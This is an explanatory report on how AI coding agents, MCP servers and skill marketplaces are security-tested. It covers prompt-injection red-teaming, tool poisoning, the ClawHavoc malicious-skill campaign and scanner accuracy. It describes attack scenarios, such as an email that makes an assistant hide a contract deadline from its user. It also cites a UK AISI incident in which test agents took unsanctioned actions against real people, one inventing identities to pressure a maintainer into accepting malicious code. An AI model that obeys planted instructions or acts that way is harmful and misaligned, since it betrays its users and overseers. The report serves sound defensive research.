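Johann Rehberger's Month of AI Bugs, largely spare-time work, gives a better idea of what one person can do. Embrace the Red's *Wrap Up* lists 29 posts from August 2025, which name 15 products. Windsurf, a coding tool, got four posts, and Devin, Google Jules, Amazon Q Developer and Amp got three each. A later conference paper on the project, *Agentic ProbLLMs* (2026), puts the total at over two dozen previously unknown vulnerabilities. Some let an attacker run commands or steal data without any user action. Rehberger found flaws in every coding agent he reviewed.

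This suggests that skilled people were scarce relative to the number of tools. Several of the products came from the largest software companies. If many experts had been examining them, a part-time researcher would have struggled to find two dozen previously unknown flaws. Money may have been a smaller obstacle, at least for an individual product, since one of the posts is about spending $500 to test Devin.

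But the list also shows that one skilled person can cover many tools, because the tools shared so many mistakes. Posts on Jules, Amp, Amazon Q Developer and Windsurf all describe instructions invisible to a human reader. Both Claude Code and Amazon Q Developer could leak data through website-address lookups. Once a researcher has worked out such a technique on one tool, trying it on the next takes much less effort. A hundred people with Rehberger's skills could probably try all the known techniques on every major agent soon after its release.

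That would still be a broad survey, and an in-depth review takes much longer. Rehberger mostly looked for ways to hijack an agent through prompt injection. A full review would also cover the ordinary code of the harness, which accounted for most of OpenClaw's advisories. The AI testers that reached OpenClaw first also fell short of a full review. Hackian needed about 1 hour and 40 minutes to find one route to a complete takeover, and checking for others would have taken longer.

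The study *Agents of Chaos* gives some idea of how much work longer tests take. According to OpenClaw's blog, twenty researchers attacked six OpenClaw agents for two weeks. If they worked full time, that is 40 weeks of labour, most of a working year for one person. Steinberger complains that the researchers had turned off the tool's safeguards and given it broad access to the machine, so the failures they found do not describe a normal installation. Testing the normal set-up as thoroughly would presumably take about as much work again, and few agentic tools will ever be tested that much.

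### The long tail of MCP servers

OpenClaw is one program with a large audience, but MCP servers are far more numerous and hardly anyone is watching most of them. A scan cited in *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) found more than 21,000 reachable from the public internet by May 2026. Padilla, an independent researcher, tried to test as many as possible while they were running.

Padilla first collected likely addresses from eleven sources, such as code-sharing sites and public records of website certificates. A program then sent each address the protocol's opening message to see whether an MCP server answered. Four rounds between 15 and 24 July confirmed 640 servers. A second program, with 34 kinds of test, examined 414 of them. The others rejected the test messages, answered in the wrong format or had gone offline. Padilla checked the stronger findings by hand and ended up with 68 reportable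 flaws. One let strangers query a server's database, and another gave them a way into its internal network.

In the study, 91.8% of the tested servers lacked OAuth, a common standard for logging in, though a server without OAuth may still require a password or key. In the round of 21 July, Padilla also found that anybody could call the tools on 106 of 464 servers (23%) without any credential.

Padilla wrote up the project's 68 advisories in about ten weeks, roughly one per working day. At the rate the project covered servers, one person would need nearly ten years to cover all 21,000. A team could divide the work, and the testing programs could run on more machines, but someone would still have to confirm the programs' findings.

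The servers also keep disappearing. Of the 464 that Padilla confirmed on 21 July, 193 (41.6%) no longer responded three days later. Some were probably only offline temporarily, since developers restart test servers and close their laptops. The servers that Padilla rated critical tended to last longer, with only 9 of 41 missing after three days. Padilla suspects that people were using these for real work, which is plausible, though 41 servers is a small sample. A server that disappears quickly gives attackers less time, but the same faulty code can reappear at a new address, where nobody will connect it with the earlier report.

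A census of the official MCP registry, the public list of available servers, covers far more of them in less depth. In *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) collected all 21,643 servers listed in August 2026 and scanned the source code of 14,353 for 31 patterns that often indicate a weakness. When Kraishan checked 294 of the scanner's findings by hand, 165 were real. The error rate varied widely by type of weakness. For unpinned dependencies, where a server accepts whatever version of somebody else's code is current, 39 of 42 findings were real. For command injection, where outside text can end up running as a command, only 7 of 42 were.

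The two studies report very different rates of tool poisoning, in which a server's descriptions of its own tools contain hidden instructions for the model. Padilla's program flagged it on 47 of 414 servers, and Kraishan's scanner flagged it on none of 14,353. The studies applied different tests to different sets of servers. Padilla's tests covered more kinds of tool poisoning, while Kraishan's patterns could not recognise disguised instructions. Padilla also warns that such counts are estimates. Someone would have to examine the flagged servers closely to find out how common the problem is.

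### Why a review goes stale

Suppose the owner of our email assistant wants to add an MCP server for invoices. A friend who knows about security reads the server's code and finds nothing wrong, so the owner installs it. The next day, the server's author publishes a new version that sends a copy of every invoice to another company. The friend assessed the original version correctly, but the assistant no longer uses it.

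Changes like this are common in the registry, though most are surely harmless. Of the 8,900 servers with more than one published version, Kraishan found that 51.1% had changed their description, packages or internet address. In 40.6%, the meaning or destination changed while the identifying names stayed the same, which Kraishan calls silent drift. For many of these servers, only the description changed. The 370 that moved to a different host under the same name are more worrying, because a routine move to a new provider looks the same as a takeover by an attacker, and the protocol doesn't notify users of either.

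Among servers that changed, the median time from first publication to first change was less than a day. The registry doesn't record tool definitions, so nobody can use it to check whether a tool still does what it did when the reviewer approved it.

OpenClaw's code changes are public, but they come too fast for any human reviewer to follow. heise's *Constant patching* reports that the developers release several versions a week, usually with security fixes, and that the news site had given up covering each one. If "several" means three, about six new versions would have come out during the *Agents of Chaos* team's two weeks. GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it* reports more than 80,000 commits, or recorded changes to the code, by 26 August 2026, an average of about 290 a day since launch. Few tools change this fast, although most products in the AI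 Agent Index were also new or recently updated.

Security fixes also make earlier reviews out of date. OpenClaw passed settings to its containers without checking them, so a bad setting could give the agent access to the whole machine. The fix added 691 lines and removed 6, and it included a new file of checks that no earlier reviewer could have examined. The fix surely made OpenClaw safer, but somebody should have reviewed the new code too.

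Reviews of a tool's design stay useful longer than lists of its bugs, as long as the makers keep the design. Between 22 and 24 February, OpenClaw's maintainers patched three separate ways around its check on commands, so a list of those bugs was out of date within days. But all three came from the same bad assumption about command text, and a reviewer who had pointed out that assumption at the start of February would still have been right after the third patch.

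Reviewers can also check only what has changed. OpenClaw now runs automated tests of its agent on every proposed change, and its maintainers use AI tools to review code, much of which AI wrote. For MCP servers, Kraishan suggests that the user's software remember the host and the exact package it first connected to, and warn the user if either changes. The owner of the email assistant would then at least know when to call the friend back. Kraishan also wants the registry to record tool definitions and to ask users for consent again when a server moves to a new host.

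### Famous tools and obscure ones

Researchers came to OpenClaw because it was famous. Ethiack became interested because of the hype on social media, and depthfirst called the tool the hottest agent in tech in the first heading of its post. Steinberger writes that "every CVE against OpenClaw is a career trophy". The user vincentkoc, the second-largest contributor to the first 73 advisories, appears to be Vincent Koc, now chief architect of the OpenClaw Foundation. Koc told GitHub that he turned to security to get the attention of Steinberger, who had been ignoring him.

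Researchers also tend to concentrate on well-known tools. Ethiack and depthfirst found the same flaw within days of each other, while hardly anyone was looking at thousands of smaller tools. It makes sense to start with the tools that have the most users, since a flaw there can hurt more people, but OpenClaw was also a small tool until the last week of January. Researchers who wait for a tool to become popular will begin just as the number of people at risk is growing fastest.

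Counts of flaws are also hard to compare, because they depend partly on how closely researchers have looked. OpenClaw has 470 advisories, but a rival with three may just have had less scrutiny. Even within one project, a rise in the count can be hard to interpret. Li and colleagues found that a public tracker had added nine OpenClaw entries in four days in March, but they could not tell whether the project had become less secure or researchers had started looking harder.

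Most MCP servers are too obscure to attract attention. Nearly half of those that Kraishan scanned had no stars at all. There is only modest evidence that popular servers, which might be reviewed more carefully, have fewer weaknesses. The scanner reported a high-severity finding in 7.5% of the most popular tenth of servers, compared with 18.6% of the second least popular tenth, with no steady trend in between. Kraishan suggests that servers near the bottom of the popularity ranking may be visible enough for people to install them but not enough for anyone to review them. The data cannot confirm this, and many of the scanner's findings were false alarms.

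Automated testing could reduce the bias towards famous tools, because a program can examine an unknown server as easily as a well-known one. Padilla found serious flaws this way in software that few researchers would have chosen to look at. Somebody still has to decide to run the tests, though, and finding a flaw in an obscure server does little for a researcher's career.

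## What testing before release finds and misses

Makers of agentic tools can test them before launch or pay others to do so, but most publish little about these tests. The published results mostly show how well the model resists hostile text, while several serious flaws that outside researchers later found were in the ordinary software around the model.

### How much testing is visible

For each of the 30 agents in their index, Staufer and colleagues looked for eight kinds of safety information, including guardrails, test results and third-party testing. They found nothing public for 135 of the 240 entries. The developers of 25 agents disclosed no results from internal safety tests. The index documents third-party testing for only three: Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT and Codex. Four agents had their own system card, a document in which a developer describes a product's tests and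 safeguards. These were ChatGPT Agent, Codex, Claude Code and Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. (A case study in the same paper counts only two, perhaps because it isn't always clear whether a card describes an agent or the model inside it.)

An agent with a blank entry may still have been tested. The index uses "none found" when the researchers saw no public information and "none" when they confirmed an absence. They worked from public documents and did no testing of their own. They gave each company four weeks to correct its entry, but only four of the 30 sent substantive comments. A company can also test its agents without publishing the details. HubSpot, which sells software to sales teams, had its Breeze agents put through a penetration test, in which hired testers attack a product as a criminal would, but it published neither the method nor the results.

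Companies can have good reasons not to publish their test results. OpenAI, for example, withholds the details of successful prompt injections to avoid showing attackers what works. But companies with good results have more reason to publish them, so published results probably make the industry's tools look more secure than they are. Customers comparing two tools also can't tell whether a company that published no results ran any tests.

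### ChatGPT Agent before and after launch

The closest thing to a direct comparison comes from ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI launched on 17 July 2025. Outsiders examined it before and after launch, and OpenAI described their findings.

According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), several cybersecurity organisations tried to hijack the agent with prompt injections during its development. They concentrated on stealing data, while OpenAI's own staff did the same. Their work informed a set of tests for the model. The table compares how often the model resisted with the scores of Operator, an earlier OpenAI browser agent, running on the model o3.

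| Test | ChatGPT Agent | Operator with o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Ignoring planted instructions, text browser | 99.5% | no score given |
| Ignoring planted instructions, visual browser | 95% | 89% |
| Protecting data already in the conversation | 78% | 80% |
| Protecting data the agent would have to fetch | 67% | 75% |

The tests found that one attack in three got past the model in the hardest set, where the older product did slightly better. OpenAI launched the agent with more safeguards around the model. Filters looked for injections, and the agent asked its user before steps such as a purchase. It also paused if the user turned away while it was working in a bank or email account. OpenAI switched off the agent's memory and restricted what its command line could reach on the internet. The scores cover only the model, so they don't show how often an attack would have got past the model and safeguards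 together.

The system card describes far more testing for a different danger, that a user might get help with biological weapons. Sixteen testers with relevant doctorates made 179 submissions, of which 16 exceeded OpenAI's risk thresholds. OpenAI either fixed these or decided on review that the content was allowed. The research group FAR.AI spent 40 hours over two weeks and found three partial weaknesses. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the system over four rounds, trying again after OpenAI patched it, and found seven attacks that worked across many different requests. OpenAI patched all seven.

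This kind of testing can remove serious problems before launch, at least when the testers have time and the maker responds between rounds. But these testers were checking whether a user could get dangerous information out of the agent, so their results are weak evidence about whether a stranger's web page could take it over.

The US testing body CAISI had early access to OpenAI's product but found two security flaws only when it tested the released version. Both were conventional software flaws, which CAISI combined with agent hijacking, its term for indirect prompt injection, in an attack that worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem in one day. It dates the collaboration to July, so CAISI probably found the flaws within about two weeks of the launch.

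This case doesn't show whether testing works better after release than before. CAISI's team may have succeeded because it knew both conventional hacking and AI, a combination the earlier testers may have lacked. It may also have had more time, or the released version may have differed from the prototype. OpenAI doesn't say how many hours each team spent or whether the prototype contained the same flaws. A fair comparison would give two equally skilled teams the same version for the same amount of time, one before launch and one after.

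The case shows that a rich and careful company can test an agent with several outside teams and still launch it with a flaw that lets an attacker pose as the user. It also shows that early access can help after release, since CAISI already knew the product's design when it started work on the released version. Nearly all the detail comes from OpenAI, which had an interest in presenting the flaw as quickly fixed. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) confirms the collaboration but refers readers to the companies' own posts for the improvements.

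### The Gray Swan competition

Most tests for prompt injection involve a few teams at most, but Gray Swan opened its test to the public, with support from AISI and several AI developers. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times (3.2%).

Each of the 41 scenarios starts with a conversation in progress. In one, the user has asked an email assistant to check for urgent messages, and the assistant is about to read a marketing email. The participant writes that email, which has to make the assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary, so that the user misses the deadline. A program checks whether the agent took the harmful action, and a language model then judges whether the agent's reply hid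 this from the user. In most scenarios, an attack has to pass both checks.

Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants found at least one successful attack on every model, according to CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*. Gray Swan (2025) describes an earlier contest, held in spring 2025, that produced 62,000 successful attacks in 1.8 million attempts on 22 models, or about 3.4%. The two contests used different models and scenarios, so comparing their averages doesn't show a trend.

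These rates are hard to compare with those of real attacks. Participants could read the whole conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause. Real attackers seldom have either advantage, so Dziemian and colleagues treat the rates as an upper bound for attacks that get a single turn. However, participants also had to hide the attack, which lowers the rates, and a thief may not care whether the victim notices an hour later. The participants also shared a prize pool of $40,000, less than some single break-ins would be worth.

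### Why a low rate still leaves risk

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The table applies this formula to the lowest and highest success rates in the competition.

| Attempts | At 0.5% per attempt | At 8.5% per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 8.5% |
| 10 | 4.9% | 58.9% |
| 100 | 39.4% | over 99.9% |
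| 1,000 | 99.3% | over 99.9% |

An attacker has a better than even chance of succeeding at least once within eight attempts against the weakest model and within 139 against the strongest. Even 139 attempts is a small number for someone who sends email automatically.

Independence means that every attempt has the same chance of success, whatever happened on the others. The competition's results don't fit that assumption very well. Participants made about 12,000 attempts on Claude Opus 4.5, or roughly 324 for each of the 37 scenarios in the final results. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success and attempts were spread evenly, participants should have broken about 30 scenarios, but they broke 13. Participants chose their own scenarios, which may explain part of the gap, but successes seem to have been concentrated in the weaker scenarios. The table probably exaggerates the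 risk for an agent in a stronger set-up.

The assumption fails in the other direction too, because attackers reuse what works. Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks against the same Claude and GPT models, and at least half worked again. After one success, the next attempt's chance of success is therefore closer to 50% than to 0.5%. Attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 also worked 44% to 81% of the time on the other models in the competition. One template, with small changes, worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

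If an attacker sends one message to each of 10,000 assistants and the average success rate is 0.5%, the expected number of hijacked assistants is 50, whether or not the outcomes are independent. Independence only affects how far the actual number is likely to stray from 50. If all 10,000 assistants run the same model and receive the same text, the attacker might hijack none of them or thousands.

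### Newer figures

Models have changed a lot since then, and Gray Swan has repeated the competition. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) lists rounds in April, June, July and August 2026. Reflection also ran its own tests on Beam, its first openly downloadable model, and on ten other models. In each test, it planted one fixed message in something the agent read, such as an email. In the larger of two test sets, with 949 attacked tasks per model, the message succeeded in 3.1% of tasks for Beam, 43.4% for a model called Inkling 1T, and none for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

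Zero successes in 949 tasks is a good result, but the true success rate could still be around 0.3%. That figure comes from a standard rule of thumb, which puts the upper limit at about 3 divided by the number of trials, again assuming independence. The limit applies only to this message, and Reflection warns that its results don't measure robustness to attackers who adapt their text to the model.

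Reflection hired Gray Swan to test that as well. Gray Swan's automated attacker had up to 200 attempts at each scenario, and the scenarios included 85 recorded agent tasks for prompt injection. Single attempts rarely worked, but in most scenarios at least one attempt succeeded. Gray Swan had trained the attacker against Claude models, so it may have been weaker against Beam than an attacker built for Beam would be.

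Anthropic's 2026 results for Claude Fable 5.1 show how much the results of the two kinds of test can differ. On a benchmark of known attacks, the chance of at least one success within 15 tries was 1.0%. If every try were independent and equally likely to work, the chance within 200 tries would be about 12.5%, or 5 of 40 scenarios. The trained attacker broke 31 of 40. Those were different scenarios, all involving coding, so the gap isn't entirely due to persistence and adaptation. Still, an estimate based on the benchmark would have been far too low for the trained attacker.

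### What the tests leave out

The most obvious limit on testing before release is time. CAISI needed further analysis to turn the two flaws it found in ChatGPT Agent into a working attack. A team with a fixed deadline might have stopped after reporting two seemingly harmless bugs.

Testers also have to decide in advance what to test. A benchmark with fixed scenarios lets them compare models, but developers can train against it, and attackers aren't limited to its scenarios. CAISI argues that security tests therefore have to keep changing. Dziemian and colleagues cite work from 2025 in which newer attacks easily got past defences with a reported attack success rate of zero. Their own competition gave each attacker only one turn, so it couldn't test attacks that build up over several emails.

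A larger problem is that many tests examine a model without the harness that customers will use. The harness can change the result enormously. Reflection added a short policy to its own harness, telling the agent to treat anything it reads as data and to ignore instructions in it. In the test where the planted message had hijacked Inkling 1T in 43.4% of tasks, the rate fell to 1.1%. The same model could therefore look hopeless or quite safe, depending on a paragraph that its developer didn't write. (The policy faced only the one fixed message, and an attacker who knew the wording might get around it.)

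Tests of a model's resistance to hostile text also don't reveal bugs in the ordinary code. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes a flaw in Claude for Chrome, the extension that lets Claude act in a user's browser. The extension waited for a click before it started certain built-in tasks, but never checked that the click came from a person. Any other extension on the same browser could fake a click and have Claude read the user's email. The security company Manifold published the flaw in July 2026. Anthropic's browser tests of Claude Opus 5, in which no attack got past the model and its two filters, would presumably have missed the flaw, because the model was doing what the extension told it to do.

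OpenAI had a similar problem with Workspace Agents, a version of its agents for companies. OODA Loop's *OpenAI Fixes ChatGPT Agent Flaw* reports that researchers at Zenity Labs could trick an employee into launching an agent under an attacker's control. They used a form of cross-site request forgery, a long-known web bug in which a hostile page makes the victim's browser send a request on the victim's behalf. Townsend reports in SecurityWeek that Zenity disclosed the flaw to OpenAI on 4 June and that it was fixed on 8 June. An experienced web tester with access to the whole product could have found the flaw before release, but testing the model with many more prompt injections probably wouldn't have revealed it.

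Finally, the product may change during or after the test. While the biosecurity group SecureBio was testing ChatGPT Agent, the agent apparently stopped carrying out long chains of searches and began answering after a single short step. Its scores on the affected tests dropped below those of the older o3 model. OpenAI also described several of its launch restrictions, including the lack of memory, as choices it might revisit, and a test of an agent without memory is weak evidence about a later version that has it.

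Evaluators have recently had to make some tests less realistic. In July 2026, AI agents that UK AISI was testing for hacking ability took unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs, according to its *Incident Report*. In the worst case, an agent invented identities to pressure a software maintainer into accepting malicious code, but the maintainer refused. AISI had deliberately allowed the agents access to the open internet. It now requires evaluators to justify such access each time, and it is building finer controls that should keep some of the realism. An agent in a closed network encounters only the pages and people its testers thought to include, which makes the test less informative when the danger comes from content written by strangers.

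### Government access before release

Governments have started to examine AI before its public release, but mostly models. The current US scheme comes from *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), dated 2 June. The order told agencies to design a voluntary framework, which Frazier and a co-author describe in Lawfare. A developer could ask the government whether its model counts as a "covered frontier model". The developer could then give the government and "trusted partners" early access so that they could find and patch vulnerabilities before the public release. The National Security Agency would lead the classified tests used to decide which models are covered.

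The government's review can last up to 30 days and concentrates on advanced cyber capabilities, according to *License to model* (2026), a briefing by the law firm HSF Kramer. Just Security notes that the order counts the 30 days back from the release to trusted partners, which may come before the public release, and that it never defines "trusted partners". The order also doesn't specify how long those partners have the model before everyone else. As of July 2026, the government had not published the framework's procedures, standards or definitions.

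It is also debatable how voluntary this is. The order says it creates no licensing requirement, but the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the administration's actions together amount to one. Ten days after the order, for instance, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos model. Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026) reported on 10 July that the latest models from OpenAI and Anthropic had received the government's go-ahead before wide release. Review before release already seems to be part of launching a model, at least for the biggest developers.

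A review of cyber capabilities tests whether a model could help somebody attack a bank or a power grid, which is a separate question from whether a stranger's email could hijack an assistant built on that model. The answer to the first question doesn't predict the answer to the second very well. Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak and statistically insignificant link between a model's score on hard science questions and its resistance to injection. So even a thorough review under the framework could leave the main weakness of agentic tools untested, along with everything in the harness.

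The pending bills have much the same scope. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026. It would require large frontier developers to undergo independent audits and publish transparency reports, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. The essay *Congress moves at tech pace* describes the bill as the core of a 269-page draft, the Great American AI Act. ArcaMax reports that the draft defined large developers as those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The draft also included a federal testing programme, which Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes as voluntary and designed for models.

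Trahan has since revised the FRONTIER Act, and Hashim and colleagues report that the new version sets no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act would go further by letting the government stop a release, but they too are about the most capable models. None of the three was law in early December 2026.

An audit of OpenAI or Anthropic might cover ChatGPT Agent or Claude Code, because the same company makes both the model and the tool. A small maker that builds a harness around someone else's model would fall outside all of these schemes. OpenClaw was in this position in January 2026, when it had one maintainer and no model of its own.

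## How well marketplaces screen add-ons

Skill marketplaces have already tried review before release on a large scale, while Congress is still debating it. ClawHub, OpenClaw's official marketplace, runs automated security checks on every uploaded skill and had issued verdicts on more than 67,000 by the end of May 2026. The checks catch known malware fairly well but are much less reliable when the harm lies in plain-language instructions. They also flag so many harmless skills that no small team could review them all by hand.

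### The ClawHavoc campaign

ClawHub opened in January 2026 with almost no checks. Anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could publish a skill, according to The Hacker News (2026). *ClawHavoc*, a report by the Chinese antivirus company Antiy, dates the first malicious skill to 27 January. On 31 January, seven accounts uploaded 386 malicious skills, and one of those accounts uploaded 354 of them.

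The next day, Koi Security (2026) published an audit of all 2,857 skills then on the site. It classed 341 (12%) as malicious and attributed 335 of them to a single campaign it named ClawHavoc. The skills were disguised as useful tools, such as cryptocurrency trackers and video summarisers. They included instructions to first install a helper program, which stole passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. The program was stored on other websites, so the skill itself didn't need to contain anything but text.

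Antiy had counted 1,184 malicious packages on ClawHub by 5 February, more than the 824 Koi reported on 16 February, when the site had grown to over 10,700 skills. Antiy searched the site's whole upload history, including packages already removed, while Koi counted what it found as it scanned the growing catalogue. They may also have defined "malicious" differently. Both companies sell security products, so neither is disinterested.

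All three totals probably overstate the number of distinct attacks. Two accounts uploaded 1,067 of Antiy's 1,184 packages, and Koi found nearly identical tactics throughout the main campaign. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (Yang, Ying and colleagues, 2026) started with 703 malicious skills from real marketplaces and had only 193 left after removing duplicates.

Nobody knows how many people the campaign harmed. Antiy found 60 malicious packages from one account still available, with 14,285 downloads in total. However, a download did no damage unless someone followed the instructions, and some downloads may have been automated.

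### ClawHub's checks

ClawHub first responded by adding a button for reporting skills and hiding any skill that more than three users had reported. This depends on users noticing the problem, and four accounts could presumably hide a competitor's harmless skill.

Later in February, ClawHub began sending skills to VirusTotal, a service that checks files with about 70 antivirus engines. A language model at VirusTotal also summarised what each package did. ClawHub approved skills with a benign result, put a warning on suspicious ones and blocked downloads of malicious ones. It repeated the scans daily. The first scan ran after publication, so a harmful skill could be available until the result arrived. OpenClaw acknowledged that a skill giving an agent harmful instructions in ordinary language "won't trigger a virus signature".

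ClawHub then added ClawScan, its own AI reviewer. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, studied the marketplace from February to May and found five harmful skills that these checks had not blocked. Two used ClawHavoc's fake-prerequisite trick with new servers. Another, which contained a file too large for many scanners to process, was still available in mid-May, although a different company had described it in March.

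The last two harmful skills were financial schemes rather than conventional malware. One had the agent recommend financial products through links that earned the publisher a commission. The other had agents pool cryptocurrency to profit from launching new tokens. ClawHub deleted all five skills after Unit 42 reported them. Five cases are too few to estimate how often the checks failed, but they show that even a known trick could get through.

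Since June the checks have come before publication. ClawHub's static analysis, VirusTotal and NVIDIA's SkillSpector scan each new version of a skill. ClawScan, a language model, then weighs their results along with the skill's origin and moderation history, and rates the skill clean, suspicious or malicious. OpenClaw treats SkillSpector's findings as advice, so they never block a skill automatically. By late November, OpenClaw had also added Tencent's scanner, AI-Infra-Guard, to the process.

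According to the listing for ClawHub's *AIG Scanner*, ClawScan reads a skill's files but does not run them. It could therefore miss behaviour that appears only when an agent uses the skill. Other marketplaces screen less. Yang and colleagues list no scanner for SkillsMP, which indexes more than four million skill files.

### Why the scanners rarely agree

*ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026), a study by the OpenClaw Foundation and NVIDIA, provides the most detailed data. It compares the three scanners' results with ClawScan's verdicts for the latest versions of 67,453 public skills as of 31 May. ClawScan judged 41,743 skills clean, 25,504 suspicious and 206 malicious.

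| Scanner | What it mainly looks for | All skills flagged | Suspicious skills flagged | Malicious skills flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | Known malware and disreputable web addresses | 7.7% | 12.7% | 150 of 206 |
| Static analysis | Dangerous patterns in code and text | 6.6% | 12.0% | 26 of 206 |
| SkillSpector | Risky instructions, excessive access and undisclosed behaviour | 48.7% | 75.3% | 14 of 206 |

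At least one of the three scanners flagged 35,600 skills, but only 468, or 0.69% of all the skills scanned, were flagged by all three. Of the flagged skills, 81.9% had a flag from just one scanner.

The scanners disagreed slightly less than these figures suggest. SkillSpector flagged nearly half the catalogue, including 91% of the skills that only one scanner flagged. If the scanners had flagged skills at the same rates but independently of one another, all three would have flagged about 167 of the same skills by chance. The actual number was nearly three times as high. Still, no two scanners shared more than 10.4% of their combined flags. A marketplace that relied only on VirusTotal or only on static analysis would miss most of what the others flagged. SkillSpector flagged 63% of the skills that VirusTotal flagged and 79% of those that static analysis flagged, but flagging half the catalogue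 at random would have caught about half of each.

Koc and colleagues say the scanners disagree because they are designed to detect different things. Suppose a skill for our email assistant tells it to upload a copy of every invoice to an outside address "for validation". The skill contains no virus, so VirusTotal would have little to detect. A scanner that reads instructions might flag the upload, but it might also flag an honest accounting skill that sends invoices to the owner's accountant. Because the two skills could use almost the same words, a reviewer has to know who owns the address and whether the user agreed to the upload to tell them apart.

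Some flags are useful even when nobody intended harm. A known OpenClaw maintainer published a skill for controlling Roku television devices, and ClawScan rated it suspicious because it could also take commands through channels that its description did not properly disclose. Another skill, which copies meeting notes to the user's computer, got SkillSpector's maximum risk score of 100 and a clean verdict. It worked as described but needed sensitive access.

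Oddly, SkillSpector flagged 32.7% of the clean skills but only 6.8% of the malicious ones. Koc and colleagues suggest that the evidence against malicious skills was mostly in bundled code or the publisher's record, which SkillSpector doesn't fully examine. This may not be the whole explanation, since it doesn't show why malicious skills were flagged less often than clean ones. Some malicious skills may also have had no SkillSpector result, and the study counts those as unflagged.

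A language model, GPT-5.5 in 99.6% of cases, reached these verdicts after seeing the scanners' results, so they are not ground truth. VirusTotal flagged 150 of the 206 skills judged malicious, but that agreement is partly circular because its flags may have influenced the verdicts. SkillSpector also uses a language model, so its agreement with the judging model on suspicious skills may partly reflect tendencies the models share.

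The malicious category also mixes different kinds of skill. One was a browser tool that openly offered to get around websites' bot detection. A marketplace may reasonably ban this, but the tool doesn't attack the person who installs it. Koc and colleagues don't estimate how many skills are truly malicious, and propose having people label the disputed cases. The researchers work for companies that make two of the scanners and the judge, but they released the data for others to check.

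### Tests with known answers

In a study published in November 2026, Yang and colleagues collected audit reports for about 85,000 ClawHub skills. One scanner, SkillSpector, reported at least one finding of low severity or above for 91.4% of the skills, and another, AI-Infra-Guard, did so for 55.2%. SkillSpector advised against installing 45.8% of the skills. Users will probably stop reading a scanner's warnings if it issues them for nine skills in ten.

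The researchers measured how often the scanners were right by testing six of them on 886 malicious and 591 harmless skills. Some skills came from real marketplaces, and the researchers checked their labels by hand. Others came from benchmarks whose creators had written the attacks. The table shows results for five of the six scanners. Each range covers results from running the same scanner with three different language models.

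| Scanner | Malicious skills blocked | Harmless skills blocked |
|---|---|---|
| ClawHub's own static rules | 7.4% | 0% |
| SkillSpector | 68.7–94.2% | 7.0–22.2% |
| AI-Infra-Guard | 79.8–87.5% | 7.3–13.6% |
| Cisco's skill-scanner | 88.1–95.1% | 16.6–17.8% |
| skill-vetter | 92.4–94.6% | 6.3–30.8% |

In the test, ClawHub's rules never blocked a harmless skill but missed more than nine in ten malicious ones. The rules are only one of ClawHub's checks, and the test counted a skill as blocked only if they labeled it outright malicious. The best overall result came from skill-vetter, a community tool that no marketplace in the study used. With its best model, it blocked 93.0% of malicious skills and 6.3% of harmless ones.

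Even those rates would produce mostly false alarms in a marketplace where malicious skills are rare. If 206 of 67,453 skills were malicious, skill-vetter would block about 192 of them along with roughly 4,240 harmless ones, or 22 false alarms for every correct block. On ClawHub at the start of February, with 341 malicious skills among 2,857, the same rates would have given 317 correct blocks and about 160 false alarms. The scanner would thus have been most useful when ClawHub had no scanner at all. (The calculation assumes that real skills are as hard to classify as the test set, which included some harmless skills that looked malicious.)

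Access to passwords, keys or local files caused 36% of the false alarms that Yang and colleagues analysed. One scanner blocked a phone-call service's skill because it sent the service's access key back to the service, which is how a program logs in. Other scanners mistook examples in documentation for commands, or treated a file they could not read as evidence of an attack.

Scanners that use only fixed rules mostly missed malicious skills, especially those that relied on ordinary language. In a benchmark of mainly such attacks, the rules in Cisco's scanner caught 7.5% of malicious skills, and adding a language model raised this to 96.8%. However, scanners that detect harmful instructions well tend to raise more false alarms.

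Scanners with language models more often found the harmful instruction but still let the skill through. The model might rate the problem as minor, or dismiss it because the skill itself contained no harmful code. ClawHavoc's fake prerequisites exploit that reasoning. In one test, Cisco's scanner examined a video summariser from the original campaign. Its language model treated the request to install a helper program as a normal part of setup and reported no threat, although Koi had published the skill's name in February.

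Verdicts also changed when the researchers ran the same scanner again. Over three runs on the same set of real skills, AI-Infra-Guard gave inconsistent verdicts for 64.3% of them and SkillSpector for 57.4%. An attacker could try uploading the same skill repeatedly until it passed.

Some of these errors look fixable. When Yang and colleagues rewrote skill-vetter's instructions to address the failures they had found, its overall score improved in eight of nine tests. In one test with GPT-5.4, false alarms on 150 harmless skills fell from about 66 to 9, and the scanner also missed fewer malicious ones.

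### How context changes the picture

Knowing which software project a skill comes from can also help a scanner judge it. In *Context Matters*, Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) collected 238,180 skills from three marketplaces and GitHub. They found that scanners on two of the marketplaces, ClawHub and Skills.sh, failed between 3.8% and 41.9% of the skills they examined. The researchers then compared a sample of the skills that two scanners of their own had both flagged with the projects those skills came from. Of 2,887 cases, only 15 (0.52%) still looked suspicious.

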